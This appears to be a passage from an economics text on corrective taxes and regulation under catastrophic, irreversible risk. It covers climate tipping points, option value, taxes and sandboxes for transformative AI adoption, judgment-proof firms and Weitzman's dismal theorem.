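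### Carbon taxes with a risk of tipping

Climate economists calculate such a margin by putting a price on risk. If one more ton of carbon dioxide raises the chance of a 50-trillion-dollar loss by one in a trillion, the tax on that ton should be 50 dollars higher. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* separates the best carbon tax into a charge for ordinary damage and further charges for catastrophe. The calculation uses only probabilities and estimated losses, so the government can set the tax before the damage occurs.

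Early estimates of the increase were moderate. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) found that possible tipping points raised the optimal near-term tax by up to 45%. In *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the model's policymaker learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds. The tax increase grows over time, and the policy lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

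How much the risk of a tipping point raises the tax depends heavily on the speed and severity of the loss. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) models an event that gradually reduces world output by 10% over 50 years. Accounting for this risk raised the initial tax by about 50%, from about $37 to $56 per ton of carbon, and delayed the expected date of tipping by 20 years. For a faster and more severe event, the tax more than tripled.

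The right tax also depends on what people stand to lose. Cai, Judd and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies*, considered a tipping event that destroys 5% of the things nobody buys in a market, such as the services of forests. This risk raised the initial tax from $45 to $75 per ton of carbon, or to $154 if the event also destroyed 5% of ordinary consumption. But the increase to $75 depends on how hard these natural services are to replace. If people could substitute ordinary goods more easily, the risk to nature alone would add only about a dollar.

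The largest of these estimates comes from Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. They included five tipping points, among them the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and a reorganisation of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. Their estimate of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide rose from $15 to $116. Different assumptions about people's attitudes to risk and to delaying consumption raised it to $36, and tipping then multiplied it by 3.2. Under the original assumptions, tipping raised it only from $15 to $28. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, also allowed tipping points to trigger one another. According to Cai and colleagues, the tax in that study at most doubled.

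In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the tipping points from earlier studies inside a single model. Eight of them together raised the expected harm from a ton of carbon dioxide by about 25%, from $52 to $65. When the calculation also covered uncertainty about the model's assumptions, the average increase was 43%, and in about a tenth of the runs the harm at least doubled. Dietz and colleagues think their main figure is probably too low because researchers have not yet modelled some tipping points and their effects. It is still a useful check on the larger numbers, which depend heavily on assumed losses. Cai and colleagues call the size of those losses the most debatable part of their model.

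In all of these models the tax rises and remains useful, because each ton of emissions avoided lowers the chance of tipping or delays it. The tax tends to fall after a tipping point, since cutting emissions can no longer prevent that loss. A tax based on observed damage would instead rise when it was too late. The tax can also rise after a tipping point if one event makes another more likely. In the model with five tipping points, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet sharply raises the tax because it makes a change in the Atlantic circulation more probable. These calculations assume that the average loss is a sensible guide, which it may not be if damages are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme losses remain fairly likely.

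### Prices and quantities

A government can also limit emissions directly. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared a tax, which fixes the price of emissions, with a cap, which fixes the quantity. A regulator who knew what pollution control would cost could reach the same result with either. If she must choose before she knows, she cannot be sure how much firms will emit under a tax or what it will cost to meet a cap.

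In the factory town, the *q*th unit was worth 80 − *q* after production costs and caused harm of *q*. Suppose the regulator sets the best tax or cap using these figures, but each unit turns out to be worth 10 more than she expected. The table shows the result for that town and for two others, one where harm rises more slowly and one where it rises more quickly.

| Harm of the *q*th unit | Cap | Tax | Output under the tax | Best output | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
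|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*/3 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 67.5 | 4.2 | 37.5 |
| *q* | 40 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| 3*q* | 20 | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 112.5 | 12.5 |

Under the tax, output always rises by 10, which is too much. Under the cap it does not rise at all, which is too little. Where harm increases slowly, the best response to the surprise is to produce almost 10 more, so the tax does better. Where harm increases quickly, output should barely change, so the cap does better. In general, the average advantage of the tax is

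σ²(*c* − *h*)/(2*c*²)

where *c* is how fast the value of another unit falls, *h* is how fast its harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. The original factory town is an exact tie because *c* and *h* are both 1.

A known tipping point is an extreme case of steeply rising harm. If phosphorus became 2% more valuable to the farmers around the clear lake, a tax of 13.7 would let inflow rise to 0.074 and the lake would tip. A cap would limit inflow to 0.073 no matter how valuable phosphorus became to them.

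The argument for a cap becomes weaker if nobody knows where the tipping point is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. Each extra unit of inflow within that range then adds equally to the chance of tipping, so the expected harm from one more unit is constant, and Weitzman's formula favours a tax there. A cap is still the more reliable way to stay below the range, if people can afford to.

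### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Countries have no common government to tax them, so avoiding a threshold depends largely on voluntary action. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people would avoid one voluntarily, using 400 students in Magdeburg. Each student belonged to a group of ten and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at one euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

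In some groups, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others, it could be any number from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel on the computer set it after the players had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss or only that it would be between 10 and 20 euros.

| What the players knew | Average number of chips | Groups that averted the loss |
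|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when players did not know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Players who did not know the threshold proposed a higher group total, about 166 chips, and then bought about half that. Among groups that knew everything, two failed, each because a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

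Self-interest explains much of the difference. Suppose the group is one chip short of the top of the possible range, and one player is deciding whether to buy that chip or keep the last euro. If the range is 10 chips wide, keeping the euro adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 15 euros. That is an expected loss of 1.50 euros, so the player does better to buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only 75 cents. Buying the chip would avoid that loss and pay the player 5 cents, but the total of 80 cents is less than the euro it costs. Buying the last chip is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

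*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested that prediction with ranges of different widths for the threshold. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups bought enough chips to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, all ten groups suffered the loss. Scientists would therefore have to locate a real threshold very precisely before fear of it could sustain an agreement.

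They might manage this only as the threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed $120, while the rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

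Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached $120, compared with three of the ten that never learned more about where it was. Seven of the ten groups that received a warning narrowing the range to between $108 and $132 reached $120. With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the warned groups reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety.

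The poorly informed groups in this experiment contributed $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have maximised a group's expected earnings, so they were not especially selfish. To be completely safe, they would have had to contribute all the money they had. Some of the failures that follow from an unknown threshold may therefore result from reasonable gambles.

### The threshold or ignorance of it

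For voluntary agreements, not knowing where the threshold lies is the larger problem. When players know the threshold, each has a strong reason to do his share once he expects the others to do theirs, and a short discussion is usually enough to create that expectation.

The answer can be the reverse for a corrective tax or subsidy. These experiments did not test a subsidy, but the payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's first one imply what it would do. Suppose the subsidy paid each player what his next chip was currently worth to the other nine. With a known threshold of 150, all the players would buy their cheap chips, for a total of 100. They would stop there, because the next chip would cost a euro and bring the whole group only 50 cents while they were still far short of 150. Each player would then lose 15 euros. The subsidy would fail for the same reason as in Sturm's economy, where the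 first household to move brought no benefit to anyone.

If the threshold were unknown but between 100 and 200, the 101st chip would also reduce each player's chance of the loss by 1%. That chip and every one after it would be worth two euros to the group, so the players would keep buying until they reached 200 and were safe. The uncertainty makes each chip worth buying on its own, so the players don't have to make one large jump. This works only if the next chip starts to reduce the risk. If the range were 140 to 160, the players would again stop at 100.

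The climate models use the more favourable assumption, that each small increase in temperature already raises the chance of tipping. If that is right, a carbon tax can still be useful even though there is a threshold and nobody knows where it is, as long as the government charges for the risk before the damage appears. It might also be worth keeping emissions low while scientists learn more. A regulator could find a lake's exact tipping point by crossing it, but if *b* is 0.5 or less, she would learn the right tax only when it could no longer clear the water.

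## Irreversible choices under uncertainty: a tax that counts the value of waiting

A regulator who keeps emissions low while scientists learn more gives up some output but keeps a choice she might otherwise lose. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of such a choice, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year. They showed that if a project cannot be undone and more information about its costs or benefits is expected, it may be better to delay the project even when it looks worthwhile on average.

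### A forest that might contain a medicine

Suppose a landowner can clear an old forest for farming now or in ten years. The farm would earn 10 in the first ten years and 100 after that. The forest yields nothing in the first ten years, but one of its plants may contain a useful medicine, and botanists will know in ten years whether it does. If it does, the forest will be worth 160 to the public from then on, and if it does not, 20. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the example ignores interest.

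| Plan | First ten years | Later, if the plant is useful | Later, if it is not | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 10 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Never clear | 0 | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 160 | 100 | 130 |

If the only options were clearing now and never clearing, clearing now would be better, because it is worth 110 and never clearing is worth 90. Waiting is better than both, because it gives up only the farm's first 10 and avoids a 50% chance of losing 60.

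Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, measure it by assuming the forest is left standing for now and comparing the expected totals with and without the news. Without the news, the best plan in ten years would be to clear the forest, for a total of 100. With it, the average total is 130, so the option value is 30. Clearing now is right only if the farm would earn more than 30 in the first ten years. This result does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the comparison uses only averages.

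Fisher and Hanemann tried the calculation, with partly invented figures, on a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at less than $0.8 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

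Option value is often less important than this suggests. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered much less than the ordinary question of what the forests were worth.

A tax can make the landowner take option value into account. He earns the farm's income but gets nothing from the medicine, so without a tax he clears the forest now. A charge of 90, the average harm from clearing, would leave him 20 if he cleared now. If he expects the charge in ten years to equal whatever the forest turns out to be worth, he does better to wait. Half the time he will pay 20 and keep 80, and half the time he will leave the forest alone and earn nothing, for an average of 40. But if he expects the charge to stay at 90 whatever the botanists find,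 waiting brings him only 10, so he clears the forest now. Whether the initial charge makes him wait therefore depends on whether he expects the rate to change with the botanists' findings.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that people make an all-or-nothing choice, or that benefits are proportional to the amount they develop. Later economists found exceptions to their result when neither assumption holds, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that genuine exceptions are unusual. A more serious limit is that the argument for waiting assumes people will learn more whether or not anyone clears the forest. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers cases such as the release of genetically modified organisms, where people may learn only by making the irreversible commitment, so the argument for waiting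 can disappear.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

The landowner's delay did no lasting harm, but when a government delays a policy against pollution, some of the pollution that builds up in the meantime may be permanent. Acting early also has permanent costs, because a power company that installs filters cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the first kind of irreversibility is a reason to act early and the second is a reason to wait.

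Either can be stronger. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant fades by 2% a year, and each remaining ton does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, the annual harm per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Acting now is worth $500 million more than never acting. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the harm is high, is worth $87 million more than acting now. If the pollutant fades by only 1% a year, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

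Option value therefore favours whichever is easier to reverse, the polluting activity or the policy against it. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the irreversible costs of policy often have the larger effect. A tax may have an advantage because a government can lower the rate if the harm turns out to be smaller than expected. Lowering the rate cannot recover what firms have already spent on filters, but firms that expect the rate to change with new evidence may delay some of that spending.

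### A new technology that might turn out to be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with generative AI as their main example. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. They mention disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks as possible forms.

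After a disaster, each sector that still uses the new technology does damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Most sectors would want to go back to the old technology, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may not be able to give up language models even after teachers find that students learn less.

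Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. Let μ be the probability that one is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman initially set μ at 20% and λ at 0.05 a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). After 20 years without one, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

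Let *Q* be what a sector produces each year with the new technology and *R* what it produces with the old one. These grow at the rates *g* and *r*, and people discount the future at the rate ρ. The damage after a disaster is δ*Q* a year, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If damage is at least as large as output, the sector should adopt the new technology once

*Q* − *R* > μλη[*R*/(ρ − *r*) + (δ − 1)*Q*/(ρ − *g*)]

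The left side is this year's gain in output. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster happens and the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage from the new one, minus what the new one produces.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start equally productive, that the old one improves by 2% a year and that the discount rate is 4%. They also assume that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

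The better technology spreads more slowly, though not at first. With these numbers, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. But if a sector is stuck with the faster technology, the damage also grows faster. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of about 71, while one that grows at 3.8% has a present value of 500. The benefits grow faster too, but when growth is close to the discount rate, most of their value lies far in the future, so a delay of some years loses relatively little of it.

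The result depends on damage being larger than output. For sectors where it is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption. They also had little evidence for their disaster risk figures. They set the risk at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. The forecast of 40 or 60 years is therefore better read as an illustration of how slow adoption might need to be than as a timetable.

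### Calculating the tax

A private firm makes the same comparison as society, except that it bears damage of only γ*Q* a year instead of δ*Q*. If it is stuck with the technology after a disaster, the other (δ − γ)*Q* falls on everyone else. That loss grows at the rate *g* for ever, so its present value is (δ − γ)*Q*/(ρ − *g*). The firm exposes others to this loss with a probability of μλη for each year that it uses the technology. The correct annual tax is the product of the two:

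μλη(δ − γ)*Q*/(ρ − *g*)

With the figures above, μλη is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one chance in 200 a year. In a sector where damage would be three times output, the firm in the paper's illustration bears the square root of three, or 1.73 times its output, and others bear the remaining 1.27. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the tax is 0.005 × 1.27/0.014, or about 45% of what the technology produces. If it improves by 3.8%, the divisor falls to 0.002 and the tax rises to about 318%. No firm would produce if the tax were more than three times the value of its output, so the tax amounts to a ban.

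The ban is temporary because the tax falls relative to output as the quiet years pass. The table shows this sector until it adopts the technology.

| | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at the start, as a share of output | 45% | 318% |
| Year of adoption without the tax | 27 | 33 |
| Year of adoption with the tax | 35 | 48 |
| Tax in the year of adoption, as a share of output | 9% | 35% |

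Irreversibility alone therefore does not stop this tax from working, as long as the government charges it in advance. The same is true of a carbon tax that includes a charge for the risk of tipping. The tax on irreversible choices is highest relative to output at the start, before anything has gone wrong.

However, much depends on the discount rate, as in the model of clean and dirty research. If the rate were 5% instead of 4%, the tax on the faster technology would start at 53% of output, not 318%.

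### Which sectors should go first

To tax each sector correctly, a government must estimate how much damage the sector would do in a disaster that has not happened, and how much of that damage its firms would bear. A government that cannot tell sectors apart might charge them all the same rate. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can work perfectly if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also bear the most damage themselves, because those sectors will then voluntarily hold back the longest.

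Sectors where the technology is more dangerous may adopt it first. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the social media companies that carry it. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order, so these companies would still adopt the technology before firms that could use it more safely.

For this case Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox". Sectors where the possible damage is below some threshold may use the technology freely, while the rest must wait until a set date, when people will know more about the risk. They prove that some combination of threshold and date is always better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage. A sandbox combined with a uniform tax is better than either alone. The regulator still needs to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, but not the exact damage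 from each. The European Union's AI Act already makes a similar distinction, with stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The model is weaker on how society learns. It assumes that the chance of a disaster, and the speed at which people discover whether one is coming, do not depend on how many sectors use the technology. In the case with slower growth, μ falls from 20% to about 9% in the first 18 years, although no sector uses the technology in that period under the best policy. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. This is plausible for research on a system's dangerous abilities, but less so for its effects on schools or elections. If people learn mainly from use, they learn little by waiting, and a few sectors should start early as an experiment. If early use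 makes a disaster more likely, the tax should also charge each sector for the risk it adds to all the others.

### When the developer is more optimistic

The tax also depends on firms and the government agreeing about the chance of a disaster. It covers only the damage that falls on others, because the firm is expected to take its own losses into account. If the firm in the example were certain that no disaster would come, it would ignore those losses and, under the same tax, adopt the slower-growing technology after 26 years instead of 35. A higher tax would delay adoption until the right year, but to set it the government would have to know what the firm believed.

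Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their model around disagreement about the dangers of AI. They note that even leading AI researchers are far apart. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed them as overblown. In the model, a developer can release a product to everyone immediately or first test it on a limited number of users, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer bears only a small part of the harm and is at least as optimistic as the regulator.

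If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, an ex post tax equal to the actual harm would lead the developer to make the right decision at every stage. But an optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will, so it releases products that she would hold back. A developer that cannot pay for the harm has even less reason to hold back. The regulator can avoid part of this problem by charging ex ante for the harm she expects, since the developer then has to pay that amount regardless of its own beliefs.

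But the size of the test still depends on what the developer believes. Suppose a test on *m* people has a chance of √*m*/100 of showing whether the product is safe. Each test user costs society 1 on average, net of what the user gains from the product, and the tax charges this amount to the developer. The regulator thinks the answer is worth 8,000, because she could then release the product only if it was safe. She maximises 80√*m* − *m* by choosing 1,600 users. An optimistic developer thinks the product will probably pass and go on sale, so the answer is worth 12,000 to it. It maximises 120√*m* − *m* by choosing 3,600 users.

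| Policy | Test users if the developer agrees with the regulator | Test users if the developer is optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| The same tax plus 0.5 per user | 711 | 1,600 |
| A limit of 1,600 users and no tax | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The regulator could correct the optimist's choice with a higher tax, but the same rate would make a more cautious developer test too little. She also cannot ask developers what they believe and tax them accordingly, because each would pretend to be cautious to pay less.

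A limit on the number of users avoids the difficulty. Without a tax, both kinds of developer want to sell as many copies as the regulator allows, so under a limit of 1,600 users both test the product on 1,600 people. After the test, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. If the expected harm is low enough at the start, she skips the test and permits full release.

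The proof rules out only uniform taxes, which charge the same amount for every user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could work as well as the limit, for example one that charged nothing up to 1,600 users and took all the developer's revenue beyond that. After the test, even a uniform tax is good enough because the remaining decision is all-or-nothing. The regulator can set it to zero if the product is safe and to the full price if it is not. Each of these taxes works by imitating a permission or a ban, and the regulator must already know the right quantity to set it.

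"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If she is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the limit will be too strict. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for actual harm do better when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. They also cite Joshua Gans, who found that an ex ante tax can achieve the best outcome when regulators must choose among different technological paths. His model leaves out the hidden differences in belief that cause the problem in theirs.

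Regulators already use similar procedures. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a sandbox in which firms could test financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. This is the usual meaning of "sandbox", but Acemoglu and Lensman use the term for letting whole sectors use a technology while others wait. American and German authorities run comparable programmes for self-driving cars. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a voluntary example from AI, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, too, an unregulated developer runs a test if it expects to bear enough of the harm, but it tests on too many people and sometimes releases a product that the regulator would withdraw.

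This assumes that the developer can still withdraw the product after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then permits a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbids it otherwise. A tax that took all the revenue from a forbidden product would have the same effect as the ban, whatever the developer believed. But giving the second period no weight also removes the option value that Arrow and Fisher identified, since there is no later period in which better information could change the decision. A regulator who could learn from laboratory research while the product stayed off the market would have a reason to wait, at least if no rival released a similar product in the meantime. She could not safely get the same information from a test on 1,600 users if any one of them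 could copy the product and pass it on.

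## Catastrophes that can happen only once

After an irreversible release, people can at least measure the damage and charge the responsible party for it. A catastrophe that can happen only once may prevent even this, for any of three reasons. There may be no record of similar events from which to estimate its probability or size. The loss may exceed everything the responsible party owns. The victims, the courts and the tax office may not survive to collect.

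These difficulties need not occur together. Engineers know a good deal about how often dams fail, but a small company that owns a dam above a city could never pay for the city's destruction. A large company trying a new chemical process could pay for any plausible accident, but may have no record from which to estimate the risk. Only the collapse or extinction of a society would leave nobody to collect. A charge in advance can cope with a payer who is too small and with having nobody left to collect, because a modest yearly sum falls due while everyone is still alive and solvent. But it makes the missing record a greater problem, because whoever sets the charge has to estimate the harm, whereas a court can wait to see how large it is.

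### A penalty no larger than the firm

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) models a judgment-proof firm that spends *x* on precautions, which lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal spending minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If the harm exceeds the firm's assets *y* and victims sue with probability *q*, the firm instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*qy*.

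A firm worth 1 billion that could cause harm of 1 trillion therefore acts as if the harm were a thousandth of its real size. To see how this affects safety, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without precautions, and spending *x* million a year divides this chance by 1 + *x*.

| Harm the firm takes into account | Yearly spending on precautions | Chance of catastrophe per year | Yearly cost to society, including expected harm |
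|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (the full harm) | 99 million | 1 in 10,000 | 199 million |
| 100 billion | 31 million | 1 in 3,162 | 347 million |
| 1 billion (its own assets) | 2.2 million | 1 in 316 | 3,164 million |
| None | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 million |

The firm spends only about 2% of what it should on precautions, which makes a catastrophe 32 times as likely. It still spends more than a thousandth of the right amount, because the first few precautions are so effective that they are worth their cost even to a firm with little to lose.

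If nobody would be left to sue, *q* is zero and the law gives the firm no reason to take care. The firm would still spend 2.2 million if the catastrophe would destroy its own business too, but the threat of a lawsuit would not increase that amount.

The table assumes strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a negligence rule gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability. In the example, a firm would spend the full 99 million once its assets reached 250 billion, a quarter of the possible harm. A firm worth 1 billion would still prefer to be negligent.

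### Regulation and compulsory insurance

The effect of a safety rule does not depend on the firm's assets. But in Shavell's model the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all. Suppose half the firms could cause harm of 500 billion and the other half 1.5 trillion. The best single standard is again 99 million, which is too strict for the first group and too lax for the second. This mismatch costs an average of about 7 million per firm a year, whereas relying on liability would cost about 3 billion. Shavell proves that regulation alone is best when assets are low enough. When assets are larger but still less than the harm, combining a lower standard with liability does better than using either alone.

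*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats ability to pay as one of four considerations, along with the chance of escaping a lawsuit, administrative costs and who knows more about the risk. Firms usually know their own business better than officials, which favours liability. In the example, however, a regulator who underestimated the harm tenfold would set a standard of 31 million and lose society 148 million a year, about a twentieth of the loss under liability. The firm's better knowledge would make up for its limited ability to pay only if the regulator's ignorance were extreme.

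A safety standard still lets a firm operate when it shouldn't. A firm that spends the required 99 million on precautions continues to impose an expected harm of 100 million a year. If it earns 50 million after that spending, it will stay open, even though this leaves society 50 million worse off.

Compulsory insurance can correct this too, because the premium makes the firm pay for the expected harm every year. If the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium, the firm also chooses the right level of care. An insurer that cannot observe them must charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Shavell warns that a fully insured firm may then take less care than an uninsured one, which has its own assets at risk. In the example, the insurer would have to assume that the firm took no precautions and charge 1 billion a year for 100 billion of cover. That premium would take everything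 the firm owns, so the firm would close even if it meant to be careful.

Insurers can be judgment-proof as well. If the largest available policy covers 100 billion, an insurer that sold a policy for 1 trillion could not pay it in full. But the second line of the table shows that even a tenth of full cover would remove about 95% of the loss, provided the insurer can observe how much care the insured party takes. Insurance can therefore do much to prevent an accident even when it cannot fully compensate the victims.

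A government could instead admit only firms that could pay for the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is about $100,000. Requiring owners to hold $2 million in assets would exclude some who would be willing to pay the $100,000 expected harm. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, requiring firms to be able to cover it would exclude almost everyone. Courts could also hold a firm's parent company liable or send managers to prison, which may deter people whose companies have little to lose.

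### When the rarest events set the rate

An insurer or tax authority has to know the expected harm, which for rare disasters may depend mostly on events nobody has seen. For example, an activity might have a 1% chance each year of causing 1 billion in harm. Harms of 10 billion, 100 billion and so on are also possible, each rarer than the one before by the same factor.

| Each tenfold larger harm is rarer by a factor of | A harm of 100 billion occurs once in | Expected yearly harm, counting events up to 1 trillion | Expected yearly harm, counting events up to 1,000 trillion |
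|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 years | 19 million | 20 million |
| 10 | 10,000 years | 40 million | 70 million |
| 5 | 2,500 years | 150 million | 1,270 million |

If the factor is 20, the largest events hardly affect total expected harm. If it is 5, each step up adds twice as much expected harm as the last, so the right tax depends almost entirely on the largest harm anyone is willing to consider. A century of accident reports would not be enough to tell which factor is correct.

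Weitzman's dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), is a general version of this problem. It concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee a little more consumption in the distant future. The poorer people turn out to be then, the more the extra consumption is worth to them. With a standard degree of risk aversion, an extra unit is worth 1/*C*² times as much as a unit today, where *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's. People with a tenth of today's consumption would value it 100 times as much.

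If the logarithm of *C* follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a known spread, the average of 1/*C*² is finite. The extra unit is very valuable in severe poverty, but as *C* falls, the probability of such poverty falls faster than that value rises.

In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, *n*. Let *k* be a rough measure of what they knew beforehand. Each possible spread gives a different bell curve, and averaging over them produces a distribution with a fatter tail. The probability density of a very large fall then declines only as 1/|ln *C*|^(*n*+*k*). If *n* + *k* is 10, a fall in consumption by a factor of 10²⁰ is about a thousand times less likely than a fall by a factor of 10¹⁰, on this scale. But the extra unit would be worth 10²⁰ times as much. For any finite amount of data, the value eventually grows faster than the probability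 falls, so the average is infinite.

No one could survive on such tiny amounts, so Weitzman sets a floor below which people die. He derives it from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If this implies that each life saved is worth 100 years' consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 years' it is about 0.1%. A floor makes the average finite, but it still grows without limit as the floor falls. For a global catastrophe, the relevant figure is something like the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

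### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be extremely expensive.

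Nordhaus also questions whether the tail is fat enough. He examined declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that larger disasters became rare too quickly to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion. But the evidence is weaker for the worst cases. The index of how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger was 4.2 for all disasters but only 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, with a standard error of about 0.75. These were also disasters in single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world or receive help from it.

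His most useful point for a corrective tax is that the theorem contains no policy. A tax depends on marginal harm, not on all the harm that might occur. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, their expected harm, however large, should not affect how much the government spends on stopping asteroids. But when an activity makes a disaster slightly more likely, the tax on it does depend on the value of everything that would be lost, and uncertainty about that value carries over directly to the tax. This applies to a carbon tax that includes a charge for the risk of tipping points.

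Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that Nordhaus's own recommendations also rest on assumptions about conditions nobody has observed. Economists can choose among several damage formulas that give similar estimates for small rises in temperature but enormously different ones for large rises. *Testing the dismal theorem* later estimated the fatness of the tail in three widely used climate models. Results from two models did not support the theorem, and results from the third supported it only at low discount rates. Previously published estimates of climate damage, however, gave it qualified support.

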